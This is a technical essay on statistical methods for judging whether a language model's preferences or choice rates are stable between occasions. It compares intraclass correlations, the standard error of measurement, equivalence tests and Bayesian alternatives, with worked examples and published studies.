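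Shao and colleagues chose the consistency form because every item went through the same fixed set of runs and they wanted to measure consistency, not absolute agreement. This choice probably makes little difference for five runs within about a week, since there is no obvious reason for one run to score higher than the others on every item. But it could hide a real change between two occasions several months apart.

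Two features of the design may make the item-level ICCs overstate how consistently the models answer. First, the questionnaires cover qualities from fairness to sadistic impulses, and most models score high on the former and low on the latter. The resulting spread between items raises the ICC even if every model answers in much the same way. Second, the calculation uses only items with a valid answer in all five runs, so it excludes items that a model answered in some runs but not others, which is a clear inconsistency. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer in 44.9 per cent of cases, even after retries, so its ICC can cover at most 55.1 per cent of the items.

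To find out whether the profiles were specific to each model, Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on four runs and tested them on the fifth. The classifiers identified the right model from the item scores 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. This result supports the claim that the profiles differ between models, which the item-level ICC alone could not support.

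Both studies asked models to describe themselves, and stable self-descriptions may be poor evidence of what a model does. When people rated samples of the models' writing on Contreras's five scales, the average correlation between their ratings and the self-descriptions was only 0.09. A researcher who gets a high ICC from a model's stated preferences would still need to check them against its choices.

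### Why averaging raises the coefficient

Averaging $k$ independent measurements divides the error variance by $k$ and leaves the real differences between items as they were. *SpatiaLab* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning in models that process images, uses the corresponding consistency formula for its repeated runs. If $\rho_1$ is the ICC of a single measurement, the ICC of the average is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

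This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It turns an ICC of 0.50 for a single measurement into 0.80 for an average of four.

A choice rate is an average over calls, so its ICC depends on how many calls are averaged. A rate near one half has an error variance of about 0.01 with 25 calls and 0.0025 with 100. If the true rates have a variance of 0.01 across tasks, increasing the number of calls from 25 to 100 raises the ICC from 0.50 to 0.80, even though the model hasn't changed.

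The figures from Contreras also describe averages. Each scale score combines 15 runs of at least ten items, or 150 or more answers. If errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a correlation of 0.965 between 15-run averages corresponds to about 0.65 between single runs. For the responsiveness scale, the correlation of 0.991 corresponds to about 0.88. So scores can vary noticeably from one run to the next even when the correlation between averages is nearly perfect.

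Averaging can also hide differences between models. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) examined how reliably models classify users' states. For one group of measures, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much lower single-run ICC than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their ICCs for averages of four runs were comparable. Under the formula, for example, single-run ICCs of 0.70 and 0.90 become 0.90 and 0.97 after averaging over four runs. Each additional run also improves reliability less than the one before. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran language models as judges 50 times per question and found diminishing returns after about 20 runs.

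Researchers can still use averages. If their conclusions concern choice rates from 100 calls, the reliability of those rates is the relevant figure, provided they report the number of calls with it. But more calls on the same two occasions reduce only sampling noise, not a shift between the occasions. In the example of the halved rates, the agreement ICC would remain at 0.40 however many calls the researcher made.

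### The same error, a different coefficient

The main objection to the ICC is that it depends on how much the items differ from each other. Suppose the error variance is 0.01. If the tasks' true rates have a variance of 0.04, the ICC is 0.04/0.05, or 0.80. If they have a variance of 0.01, it is 0.01/0.02, or 0.50. The typical error in each task's rate is ten percentage points in both cases, so the preferences are measured equally well, but with a threshold between 0.50 and 0.80, only the first set would count as stable.

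The variance between tasks also affects how much a real change lowers the ICC. The uniform fall of 20 points gave an agreement ICC of 0.75 for the eight tasks, whose rates have a variance of 0.06. For tasks with a variance of 0.01, the same fall would give 0.33. A researcher could therefore make a preference look more stable by adding a few tasks that the model almost always accepts and a few that it almost always refuses.

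Psychologists know the problem from tests of human cognition. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, cite a project in which several laboratories tried to reproduce this effect and every attempt succeeded. Yet *Reliability and statistical power* points out that the effect often has low test-retest reliability. Hedge and colleagues explain that experimenters favour tasks in which most people show an effect of similar size. Such tasks have little variance between people, which lowers the ICC even if measurement error stays the same.

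A model could show the same pattern. If it accepted every task at a rate of about 0.90, week after week, its willingness to work would be very stable. The ICC across tasks would still be close to zero, because the small differences between the observed rates would be mostly noise.

In Contreras's data, deference had the lowest correlation between the two sets of runs, at 0.965, but the models also differed least on that scale. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.32 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.66 for responsiveness, where the correlation was 0.991. The typical size of error can be calculated from the standard deviation and the reliability coefficient, using a formula given below, and is about 0.06 points for both scales. Models therefore reproduced their scores about equally precisely on both, and the difference between the coefficients comes almost entirely from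 the difference in spread.

### Reporting the error in the original units

Supporters of the ICC have a standard reply, which is to report the standard error of measurement (SEM) next to it. The SEM is the standard deviation of the errors, in the same units as the scores:

$$\text{SEM} = \sqrt{\sigma_e^2} = \text{SD}\sqrt{1-\text{ICC}}$$

SD is the standard deviation of all the observed scores. *Three dimensional evaluation of posture in standing with the PosturePrint*, following the methodologist Weir, calls the ICC a relative measure of reliability and the SEM an absolute one. In the example with an error variance of 0.01, the SEM is 0.10, or ten points, whether the ICC is 0.80 or 0.50. The difference between two measurements has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the SEM, so the smallest change that can be distinguished from noise at the 95 per cent level is $1.96 \times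 \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM}$, or about 28 points. The study therefore could not detect moderate changes in a single task, even with an ICC of 0.80.

*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) shows why an absolute figure is useful. In the study, models marked 291 exam criteria five times each. InternVL3 had an agreement ICC of 0.874, yet its marks repeated exactly for only 49.8 per cent of the criteria, and the standard deviation of its marks for the same criterion averaged about a quarter of a mark. Pixtral had a higher ICC than Qwen2.5-VL (0.862 against 0.790) but repeated its marks exactly for fewer criteria (36.4 per cent against 41.9). A student wondering whether a second marking would change the result would learn more from the absolute figures than from the ICC.

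The SEM has its own weaknesses when the scores are choice rates. A single SEM for all tasks understates the noise for some and overstates it for others, because sampling error is largest for rates near one half. With 100 calls, the standard error is five points for a true rate of 0.50 and about two points for a rate of 0.95. The SEM also has a consistency version and an agreement version. For the halved rates, the consistency version is about 9 points and the agreement version about 21, because only the agreement version includes the common shift.

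The SEM also has no conventional threshold. Researchers often judge an ICC by labels such as "good" or "excellent", but whether an error of ten points is acceptable depends on how they intend to use the preference. The most defensible version of the rule would therefore combine an agreement ICC with a limit on the SEM that the researcher can justify, and would also require researchers to report the average change between occasions. For the eight tasks, that change is a fall of 27.5 points. Calculating it does not require splitting the variance, and the result does not depend on how much the tasks differ.

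## The case for testing that any change is small

A study that reports how far a choice rate has moved between two occasions needs a rule for deciding whether the preference is stable. Many researchers use a significance test and call the preference stable if the p-value is above 0.05. Supporters of equivalence testing say the burden of proof should instead be on the claim of stability. They want researchers to set a margin and declare the preference stable only when the data rule out any larger change.

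### When "not significant" is read as "stable"

The simple rule, which calls a preference stable when a test finds no significant change, is convenient. Every statistics package computes the p-value, most readers know the 0.05 convention, and nobody has to defend a margin. A non-significant result can also be informative. If a study has enough calls to detect a ten-point change 95 times out of 100, a change of that size would produce a non-significant result only five times in 100, so such a result is good evidence that any change was smaller.

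Significance tests may suit language models better than people. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that in psychology some true effect nearly always exists, so a larger sample would probably have found it. But a model with unchanged weights, software and settings has the same underlying choice rate from week to week, so a significant difference is a useful sign that something has been altered.

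The rule fails when the study is small. Suppose a model accepts a task in 14 of 20 calls at first and in 9 of 20 later. Its acceptance rate has fallen by 25 percentage points, and it now declines the task more often than it accepts it. But the p-value is about 0.10, or 0.20 with Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, so the researcher would report a stable preference. If the true rates were 0.70 and 0.45, studies of this size would fail to detect the difference more than 60% of the time.

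Collecting less data makes a verdict of "stable" easier to obtain. If the true rate falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the rule returns "stable" in about 90 per cent of studies with 20 calls per occasion, 44 per cent with 200, and almost none with 2,000.

Defenders of significance tests accept this criticism. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that anyone who infers the null hypothesis from an insignificant result will often miss real effects. It recommends explaining the fallacy and keeping the tests. But the fallacy is common. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* collected 278 claims about non-significant results from article abstracts and classified 174 (63 per cent) as claims that there was no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that a non-significant result can mean that there is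 no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. A researcher cannot tell which from the p-value alone.

### A stability check that chance decides

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, used non-significant test results to decide how many answers to collect. They asked six models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, how strongly a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile would express various emotions. To choose that number, they picked one question they expected to produce varied answers and collected 300 answers to it for each nationality from every model except Qwen. They then drew pairs of random subsets from the 300, with 10 answers in each subset, then 20, and so on up to 200.

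At each size they compared 20 pairs of subsets with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. They defined the answers as stable at the smallest size for which all 20 p-values were above 0.05. This size was 190 answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and also averaged 190 across models and nationalities, so they used 190 answers per question in the main study.

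The flaw is that both subsets in every pair came from the same 300 answers, so the null hypothesis was true by construction. Each p-value therefore had about a 95 per cent chance of exceeding 0.05, whether the subsets held 10 answers or 200. The chance that all 20 would exceed 0.05 was $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent.

Under the rule as stated, a size of 10 or 20 would pass more often than not, so the figure of 190 is puzzling. That figure would be less surprising if a size counted only when every larger size also passed. The last failure would then tend to fall near the top of the range, whatever the answers were, and a search up to 400 would probably have given a figure near 400.

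The study may still have collected enough answers. With 190 calls, the standard error of a choice rate is below four percentage points. But the check does not justify that number, and it does not test stability over time because it does not compare answers from different occasions. If the subsets had come from different months and the model had changed, larger subsets would have been more likely to show a significant difference. Searching for the smallest size that passed would then have favoured the least informative samples.

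### Two one-sided tests

The standard alternative comes from drug research. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, considered how to show that two formulations of a drug have equivalent average bioavailability, which is roughly how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, presented the two one-sided tests procedure to psychologists and recommended setting the equivalence margin in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter.

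Let $\Delta$ be the true fall in a choice rate between two occasions, $d$ the observed fall, and $m$ the margin. The researcher tries to reject two null hypotheses:

$$H_{01}: \Delta \le -m \qquad\qquad H_{02}: \Delta \ge m$$

Under $H_{01}$ the rate has risen by at least the margin, and under $H_{02}$ it has fallen by at least the margin. The test statistics are

$$z_L = \frac{d+m}{\text{SE}} \qquad z_U = \frac{d-m}{\text{SE}} \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

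where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the observed rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of calls. The researcher rejects $H_{01}$ if $z_L$ is above 1.645 and $H_{02}$ if $z_U$ is below −1.645, and declares the preference stable only after rejecting both. For averages of other kinds of score, Welch's t statistic can replace $z$, as in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*.

Together, the two conditions mean that the preference counts as stable if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change, $d \pm 1.645 \times \text{SE}$, lies between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90 per cent because each one-sided test allows a 5 per cent error in its own direction. Running two tests requires no correction because both must succeed for a stable verdict. If the true change is at least as large as the margin, the probability of a false stable verdict is at most about 5 per cent.

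Suppose the margin is 0.10 and the observed rates are 0.70 and 0.66. With 200 calls per occasion, the standard error of the difference is 0.047 and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.12. The data exclude a ten-point rise ($z_L = 3.0$) but not a ten-point fall ($z_U = -1.3$), so the result is "undetermined". With 2,000 calls per occasion and the same rates, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.06 and the preference counts as stable, although the difference is also statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.007.

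A researcher who relied on non-significance would have reached the opposite conclusions. They would have declared the preference stable with 200 calls (p = 0.39) but not with 2,000, even though the larger sample gave much better evidence that the change was small.

*Interaction of guidance types and the Need for Cognitive Closure*, a study of learning with wikis, lists the four possible results of running both kinds of test. A change can be equivalent to zero, significantly different from zero, both, or neither. The table shows all four with a ten-point margin.

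| Observed rates | Calls per occasion | 90% interval for the fall | Significant difference? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.69 | 2,000 | −0.01 to 0.03 | no | stable |
| 0.70, 0.66 | 2,000 | 0.02 to 0.06 | yes | stable |
| 0.70, 0.66 | 200 | −0.04 to 0.12 | no | undetermined |
| 0.70, 0.58 | 200 | 0.04 to 0.20 | yes | undetermined |
| 0.70, 0.50 | 200 | 0.12 to 0.28 | yes | unstable |

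The last two rows both show a significant difference without equivalence. In the fourth row, the model has changed, but perhaps by as little as four points. Only the fifth row's interval lies entirely beyond the margin, which is the natural requirement for declaring a preference unstable. By that standard, even the fall from 14 to 9 acceptances out of 20 is undetermined, because its interval runs from almost zero to 50 points.

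### Why high power is not enough

The best defence of the simple rule was that a non-significant result is informative when the test has high power. Drug researchers had turned this into a formal procedure, which Schuirmann calls the Power Approach. They usually tested for a difference at the 0.05 level and also required an estimated power of 0.80 to detect a difference large enough to matter.

With a ten-point margin, a power of 0.80 requires a standard error of at most about 3.6 points. A study that just meets this requirement can pass with an observed change of up to 7.0 points, because smaller changes are not significant. If more data reduce the standard error to 1 point, the largest change that can pass drops to 2.0 points. Collecting more data therefore makes the rule stricter, even though the definition of a negligible change stays the same.

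The equivalence test, by contrast, allows a larger observed change as the data improve. The limit rises from 4.1 points when the standard error is 3.6 to 8.4 points when it is 1, and approaches the margin as the standard error shrinks further. If the true change is exactly ten points and power is exactly 0.80, the Power Approach gives a false stable verdict 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the equivalence test.

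A drawback of equivalence testing is that small studies cannot pass. If both observed rates are 0.70, the 90 per cent interval extends beyond ten points in each direction unless there are at least 114 calls per occasion. Supporters would reply that a researcher with 50 calls should not be able to claim to have ruled out a ten-point change, because 50 calls are too few to do so.

### Significant differences inside the margin

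A significant difference and a stable verdict also occur together in real data. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean. The study compares accuracy across languages, not preferences across occasions, but the calculation is the same. For eight types of puzzle, they generated 2,400 puzzles in each language by the same procedure. They set a margin of ten points beforehand, to match the tolerance they had used to define difficulty levels.

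Twelve models scored well enough overall to be included. Their gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, and all 12 passed the equivalence test after correction for multiple tests. For three puzzle types, Choi and colleagues could match the English and Korean puzzles one to one, which gave 900 pairs per model. All 12 models passed the equivalence test again. But McNemar's test, a significance test based on the pairs that a model solves in only one language, was significant for four of them, with gaps of up to 4.8 points.

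The four significant results are weak evidence of real gaps, because the researchers did not correct them for multiple tests. The smallest p-value was 0.01, and with 12 models none of the four would remain significant under the correction applied to the equivalence tests. The full set of puzzles gives a clearer example. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5 per cent in English and 44.5 per cent in Korean. If the puzzles are treated as independent, the standard error of that gap is about 1.4 points, so the gap is about three and a half standard errors from both zero and the ten-point margin. This is good evidence that the gap exists and that it is smaller than ten points.

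A narrower margin can change the result of an equivalence test. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how closely ten models' answers matched reference answers. Eight models had similar scores. The researchers used equivalence tests to avoid relying on non-significance, and found that all 28 pairs among the eight were equivalent within five points, but only 24 were equivalent within three.

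*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows how much the choice between the two rules can matter. Developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and often claim that the result performs as well as the original. Singh registered in advance the commitment that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence", then examined 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task.

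In 77 per cent of these comparisons, the difference in accuracy was not significant. Only 7 per cent passed an equivalence test with a margin of two points. Most of the rest were undetermined, so they are not evidence that compression did serious damage. Eleven comparisons showed a significant difference and also passed the equivalence test. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

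### What a margin can let through

Equivalence testing controls the risk of missing a change larger than the margin, but smaller changes can matter too. If the rate at which a model picks an option falls from 0.54 to 0.46, its usual choice has reversed, yet with a margin wider than eight points and enough calls, the preference would count as stable. A researcher who cares about direction should also require both rates to be clearly on the same side of 0.5.

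A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 is also eight points, but the model now declines the task five times as often. If the concern is refusals, a margin on the ratio of refusal rates, or on the log-odds, would be better than one in percentage points. This partly supports the argument from rank order that the unit of measurement affects the verdict, but the equivalence test at least forces the researcher to choose the unit openly.

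Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose a model's choice rate is 0.70, then 0.64, 0.58 and 0.52 on four successive occasions. With enough calls, each occasion would test as equivalent to the one before, but the rate falls 18 points in total. Researchers who monitor a preference over a long period should therefore compare each new occasion with the first one, or with another fixed reference.

Another problem is that an insensitive measure will pass almost any test of equivalence. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators score coherent translations and translations patched together from the work of several systems. The average scores were 86.11 and 86.93 out of 100, which were equivalent within a margin of three points. But the scores did not show a difference that people could see. When raters were shown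 matched passages of both kinds and asked which was the work of a single translator, they chose the coherent passage 87.3 per cent of the time.

The same could happen with preferences. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, and the researcher alternates the order, every task will have a choice rate of 0.50 on every occasion. The rates will be equivalent within any margin, but they contain no information about the tasks. A finding that a preference is stable is more convincing if the researcher has shown that the same instrument detects a known difference, as Jee and Shaw did by including a question about a general audience in their film study.

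### Confidence limits for reliability coefficients

The same reasoning supports the stricter rule for intraclass correlations, which requires the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the threshold. It also applies to rank agreement. If the threshold is 0.80, the researcher has to reject the hypothesis that the underlying coefficient is 0.80 or lower. One test is enough, because only a low coefficient counts against stability.

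For a Pearson correlation, the usual method is Fisher's transformation:

$$z(r) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

where $N$ is the number of items. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* uses these formulas for the opposite purpose, to show that a correlation is close to zero, with preregistered limits of −0.15 and 0.15.

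Suppose the test-retest correlation over 30 tasks is 0.85. Its transformed value is 1.256, with a standard error of 0.192. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives 0.940, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74. The data are therefore compatible with a true correlation below 0.80, so they do not show that the threshold is met. The sample correlation would have to be about 0.89 for the lower limit to reach 0.80.

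Many published results that passed a stability threshold would look less secure under this rule. In Jee and Shaw's study, the lowest mean rho between runs was 0.831 for 200 films, against a threshold of 0.80. A single correlation of that size would have a lower confidence limit of about 0.79. Because their figure averages ten pairs of runs, it describes those 200 films more precisely than a single correlation would, but averaging does not remove the uncertainty about how the model would rank other films.

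Kim and colleagues used a rule of this kind for rankings of translation systems. They computed Kendall's tau between the rankings from coherent and patched-together documents, and compared the lower end of its confidence interval with 0.667. They got the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recomputing the statistic each time. Bootstrapping is useful for coefficients such as tau, for which Fisher's formula is not designed.

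*Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* cites simulations in which two one-sided tests for showing that a correlation is negligible did not maintain their stated error rates when samples were small and limits narrow. Approximate formulas for other coefficient rules also need checking when there are few items. Fisher's formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger set. If a researcher cares only about those 30 tasks, the interval must instead reflect the uncertainty from the limited number of calls on each task.

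### Opposite changes can cancel

Researchers with many tasks sometimes test the average change, which can hide large changes in individual tasks. Suppose a model faces ten tasks, with 200 calls per task on each occasion. Five choice rates rise from 0.40 to 0.60 and the other five fall from 0.60 to 0.40, so the model's usual choice reverses on every task. The average is 0.50 both times. If the interval for the average change allows only for sampling noise in the calls, it runs from about −2.5 to 2.5 points, which is within a ten-point margin.

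An interval that also allows for variation between tasks would be much wider here, from about −12 to 12 points, and the verdict would be "undetermined". But this protection disappears as the list of tasks grows. With 100 tasks split in the same way, the interval would run from only about −3 to 3 points.

Singh found the same kind of cancellation when comparing compressed models with their originals. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they differed on which questions they answered correctly. In the most extreme case, compression turned 17.17 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and the same share from wrong to right. The net change was zero, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1.0. With 198 questions, the 90 per cent interval for the net change extends about seven points in each direction. The comparison would therefore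 have passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin, although about a third of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

Singh therefore recommends reporting churn, the share of items whose result changed, together with the net change. A model often answers the same question differently even when its preference hasn't changed, so researchers studying preferences should compare choice rates from repeated calls on each item instead of single answers.

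The strictest remedy is to run an equivalence test on every task and require all of them to pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that two one-sided tests need none, but it makes a stable verdict harder to reach. With 500 calls per occasion, a task whose true rate is always 0.70 passes with a ten-point margin about 93 per cent of the time, but ten such tasks all pass only about 48 per cent of the time. A researcher who can tolerate a few exceptions could limit the share of tasks that move by more than the margin, though sampling noise will push some unchanged tasks over the margin.

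Another option is to test the typical size of the changes, ignoring their direction. If $d_i$ is the observed change in task $i$, $\text{SE}_i$ its standard error and $k$ the number of tasks, the mean squared true change can be estimated by

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(d_i^2 - \text{SE}_i^2\right)$$

Subtracting the squared standard errors from the squared changes removes the part expected from sampling noise. In the example with ten tasks, the squared changes would average about 0.0424, of which 0.0024 is noise. The square root of the remaining 0.04 is 0.20, so the typical change is 20 points, not zero. The preference would count as stable only if the upper confidence limit for this typical change were below the margin. Many small changes can still dilute a single large one, so the researcher should also report the change and its interval for each task.

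## The case for reporting probabilities or estimates without a pass mark

When a model's observed choice rate went from 0.70 to 0.66, with 200 calls each time, the equivalence test with a ten-point margin returned "undetermined". That result leaves out much of what the researcher has learned. The change was probably small, a fall of more than ten points is still possible, and a rise of that size is very unlikely. Bayesian statisticians would report how probable each of these is. Other critics of pass marks would publish the estimate with its interval and give no verdict.

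### The probability that the change is small

A Bayesian analysis gives an unknown choice rate $\theta$ a probability distribution. The prior distribution describes which rates the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data, and the posterior distribution describes which are plausible afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

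A flat prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $a$ acceptances in $n$ calls, the posterior is then a Beta distribution with parameters $a+1$ and $n-a+1$. In the example, the model accepted the task 140 times and then 132 times, so the posteriors are Beta(141, 61) and Beta(133, 69). The fall between them, $\Delta$, is roughly normal with a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.046, which gives

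$$P(-0.10 < \Delta < 0.10) \approx \Phi(1.30) - \Phi(-3.01) \approx 0.90$$

Nearly all of the remaining 10 per cent is the probability of a fall larger than ten points.

Many readers already mistake p-values for probabilities of this kind. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which psychology students and teachers judged six statements about a p-value of 0.01. None of the 44 students and only six of the 30 statistics teachers recognised that all six statements were false.

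With a flat prior, the posterior probability contains almost the same information as the equivalence test. The larger of the test's two p-values is 0.099, and the posterior probability of a change beyond the margin is 0.098. A rule that required a posterior probability of 0.95 that the change is within the margin would also return "undetermined". However, a reader who disagrees with the margin can still use the Bayesian report if it gives probabilities for several margins, as a passage quoted in *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point ("Null") Hypothesis* recommends for borderline cases. Here the probability that the change is within the margin is 0.56 for a margin of five points, 0.90 for ten and 0.99 for fifteen.

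The main objection is that the answer depends on the prior. Even a flat prior makes an assumption about change. If two rates are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability that they lie within ten points of each other is 0.19. If a researcher expects little change and gives $\Delta$ a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five points, the posterior probability of a small change is 0.99, compared with 0.90 under the flat prior. But this researcher would have put the probability at 0.95 before making any calls. A report should therefore give the prior probability of a small change next to the posterior one, so that readers can see how much of the confidence came from the data.

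### A region of practical equivalence

Researchers can also reach a verdict with Bayesian analysis. Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, starts from a region of practical equivalence, a range of changes small enough to treat as zero. This is the same as the margin in an equivalence test. The researcher compares it with the 95 per cent highest density interval, which consists of the most plausible values that together hold 95 per cent of the posterior probability.

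As with the equivalence test, the verdict is "stable" only if the whole interval lies inside the region. In the example the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.13, so the verdict is again "undetermined". The rule is slightly stricter than the equivalence test, which uses a 90 per cent interval. With a flat prior and a true fall of exactly ten points, this rule would return "stable" in about 2.5 per cent of studies, compared with 5 per cent for the equivalence test.

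Kruschke advises researchers to avoid discrete decisions when they can, because such decisions encourage people to ignore the size of a change and the uncertainty about it. His decision rule is for cases where someone has to decide.

### Bayes factors for no change

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. If it is 5 in favour of no change, the data were five times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. Suppose one hypothesis gives both occasions the same unknown rate, the other gives them separate rates, and all the priors are flat. With $n$ calls per occasion and $a_1$ and $a_2$ acceptances, the Bayes factor for no change is

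$$\text{BF}_{01} = \frac{(n+1)^2}{2n+1} \cdot \frac{\binom{n}{a_1}\binom{n}{a_2}}{\binom{2n}{a_1+a_2}}$$

The table applies this formula and the region rule to observed rates of 0.70 and 0.66 with different numbers of calls.

| Calls per occasion | 95% highest density interval for the fall | Region rule, ten-point margin | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.05 to 0.13 | undetermined | 6 for no change |
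| 2,000 | 0.01 to 0.07 | stable | 1.5 for a change |
| 4,000 | 0.02 to 0.06 | stable | 41 for a change |

The two methods give different results because the region rule tests whether the change is small, while this Bayes factor tests whether it is exactly zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, warns against using either result as a substitute for the other.

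The same disagreement has occurred in real data. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) reanalysed 15 null results from a project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The Bayes factor and the equivalence test disagreed on three effects from one pair of studies, with 514 and 1,153 observations. For these effects, the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with one inside the equivalence range. For the other null results, the two methods led to the same qualitative conclusion, usually that the evidence was ambiguous.

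Bayes factors are also sensitive to the prior for the size of a change. The flat priors in the table give very large changes substantial probability, so a four-point fall is improbable under the hypothesis of a change. If the researcher instead expects changes of around ten points (a normal prior with that standard deviation), the Bayes factor in favour of no change with 200 calls drops from 6 to about 1.7, which is very weak evidence. The Bayes factor also depends on the number of calls. With the flat priors, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor in favour of no change of about 1.3 with 200 calls per occasion and about 13 with 20,000.

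### Error rates in simulation

An interval Bayes factor can instead compare "the change is inside the margin" with "the change is outside it", which is the comparison that matters for stability. Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions about equivalence*, simulated comparisons between two groups with a known true difference. They applied the two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, the region rule with a 95 per cent interval, and the interval Bayes factor with a threshold of 3 or 10. They recommended the Bayes factor because the other two methods rarely detected equivalence in small samples.

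Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, replied that the Bayes factor detected equivalence more often because it allowed more false positives. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations and a common choice of prior, the Bayes factor's false positive rate in the original simulations was above 60 per cent at both thresholds, while the region rule's rate was well below 5 per cent.

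The prior explains much of this. An interval Bayes factor is the posterior odds that the difference lies inside the margin, divided by the prior odds. This prior gave a difference inside the margin a probability of only about 0.09. A Bayes factor of 3 therefore requires a posterior probability of 0.23, and a Bayes factor of 10 requires about 0.50, so the procedure could declare two groups equivalent when they probably were not.

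Campbell and Gustafson repeated the simulations with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of true difference, sample size, margin and prior. They adjusted the Bayesian methods so that a difference exactly as large as the margin would pass 5 per cent of the time. This required Bayes factor thresholds ranging from 4.0 to 196.2. After the adjustment, the two Bayesian methods detected equivalence almost equally often, whatever the prior. Both also matched a refined frequentist test that is more powerful than two one-sided tests in small samples.

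In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde's team answered that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods in practice. Few researchers do calibrate a Bayes factor, and a Bayesian need not aim to limit the worst-case error rate. Campbell and Gustafson themselves note that Bayes factors minimise the average loss if true differences are distributed as the prior assumes. But a researcher who wants to avoid false stable verdicts needs to know how often the rule would miss a large change. The error rates at the customary thresholds give that researcher a reason to calibrate the thresholds before using them.

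In *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, Göppert, Meyen and Franz reran the simulations with three possible verdicts. They also found that the interval Bayes factor was more often indecisive when the groups differed than when they were equivalent, so it favoured equivalence overall. Changing the thresholds symmetrically did not remove this bias, which was absent from the region rule and its confidence-interval counterpart. With flat priors on two choice rates and a ten-point margin, a Bayes factor threshold of 3 in each direction requires a posterior probability of only 0.41 for a verdict of "stable" but 0.93 for "unstable".

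### Publishing the estimate and its interval

McShane and colleagues reject pass marks of every kind, including those for confidence intervals and Bayes factors. They want researchers to report estimates, standard errors and intervals, and to weigh them alongside earlier evidence, the quality of the design and data, the plausibility of the mechanism, and real-world costs and benefits.

Part of their case is against testing for an effect of exactly zero, which an equivalence test does not do. They also object that a threshold turns a small difference in data into a large difference in what the researcher claims, and this objection does apply to equivalence tests. Suppose a model accepts a task in 280 of 400 calls on the first occasion. If it accepts 262 times on the second, an equivalence test with a ten-point margin returns "stable". If it accepts 261 times, the test returns "undetermined".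 With flat priors, the posterior probability that the change is under ten points is 0.953 in the first case and 0.945 in the second.

They also argue that a threshold does not remove subjective judgement, because researchers still choose which statistical test to use, how to code answers and what to exclude. For example, the earlier fall from 14 to 9 acceptances out of 20 had a p-value of 0.10 with one test and 0.20 with another.

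When someone has to act, McShane and colleagues prefer weighing harms and benefits. Suppose a false stable verdict would do $k$ times as much harm as a false unstable one. Acting as if the preference were stable then has the lower expected harm when the probability that the change is small exceeds $k/(k+1)$. This cut-off is 0.80 for $k = 4$ and 0.95 for $k = 19$. A probability of 0.90 would therefore justify treating the preference as stable in the first case but not in the second, so a study that reports only "undetermined" leaves out the number that both users need.

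### Why some researchers keep the verdict

A developer deciding whether to keep letting a model skip a task has only two options, and an interval from −0.05 to 0.13 does not determine which to choose. McShane and colleagues accept that a threshold on expected profit or cost can be useful in such cases, so the dispute is partly about which quantity the threshold should apply to.

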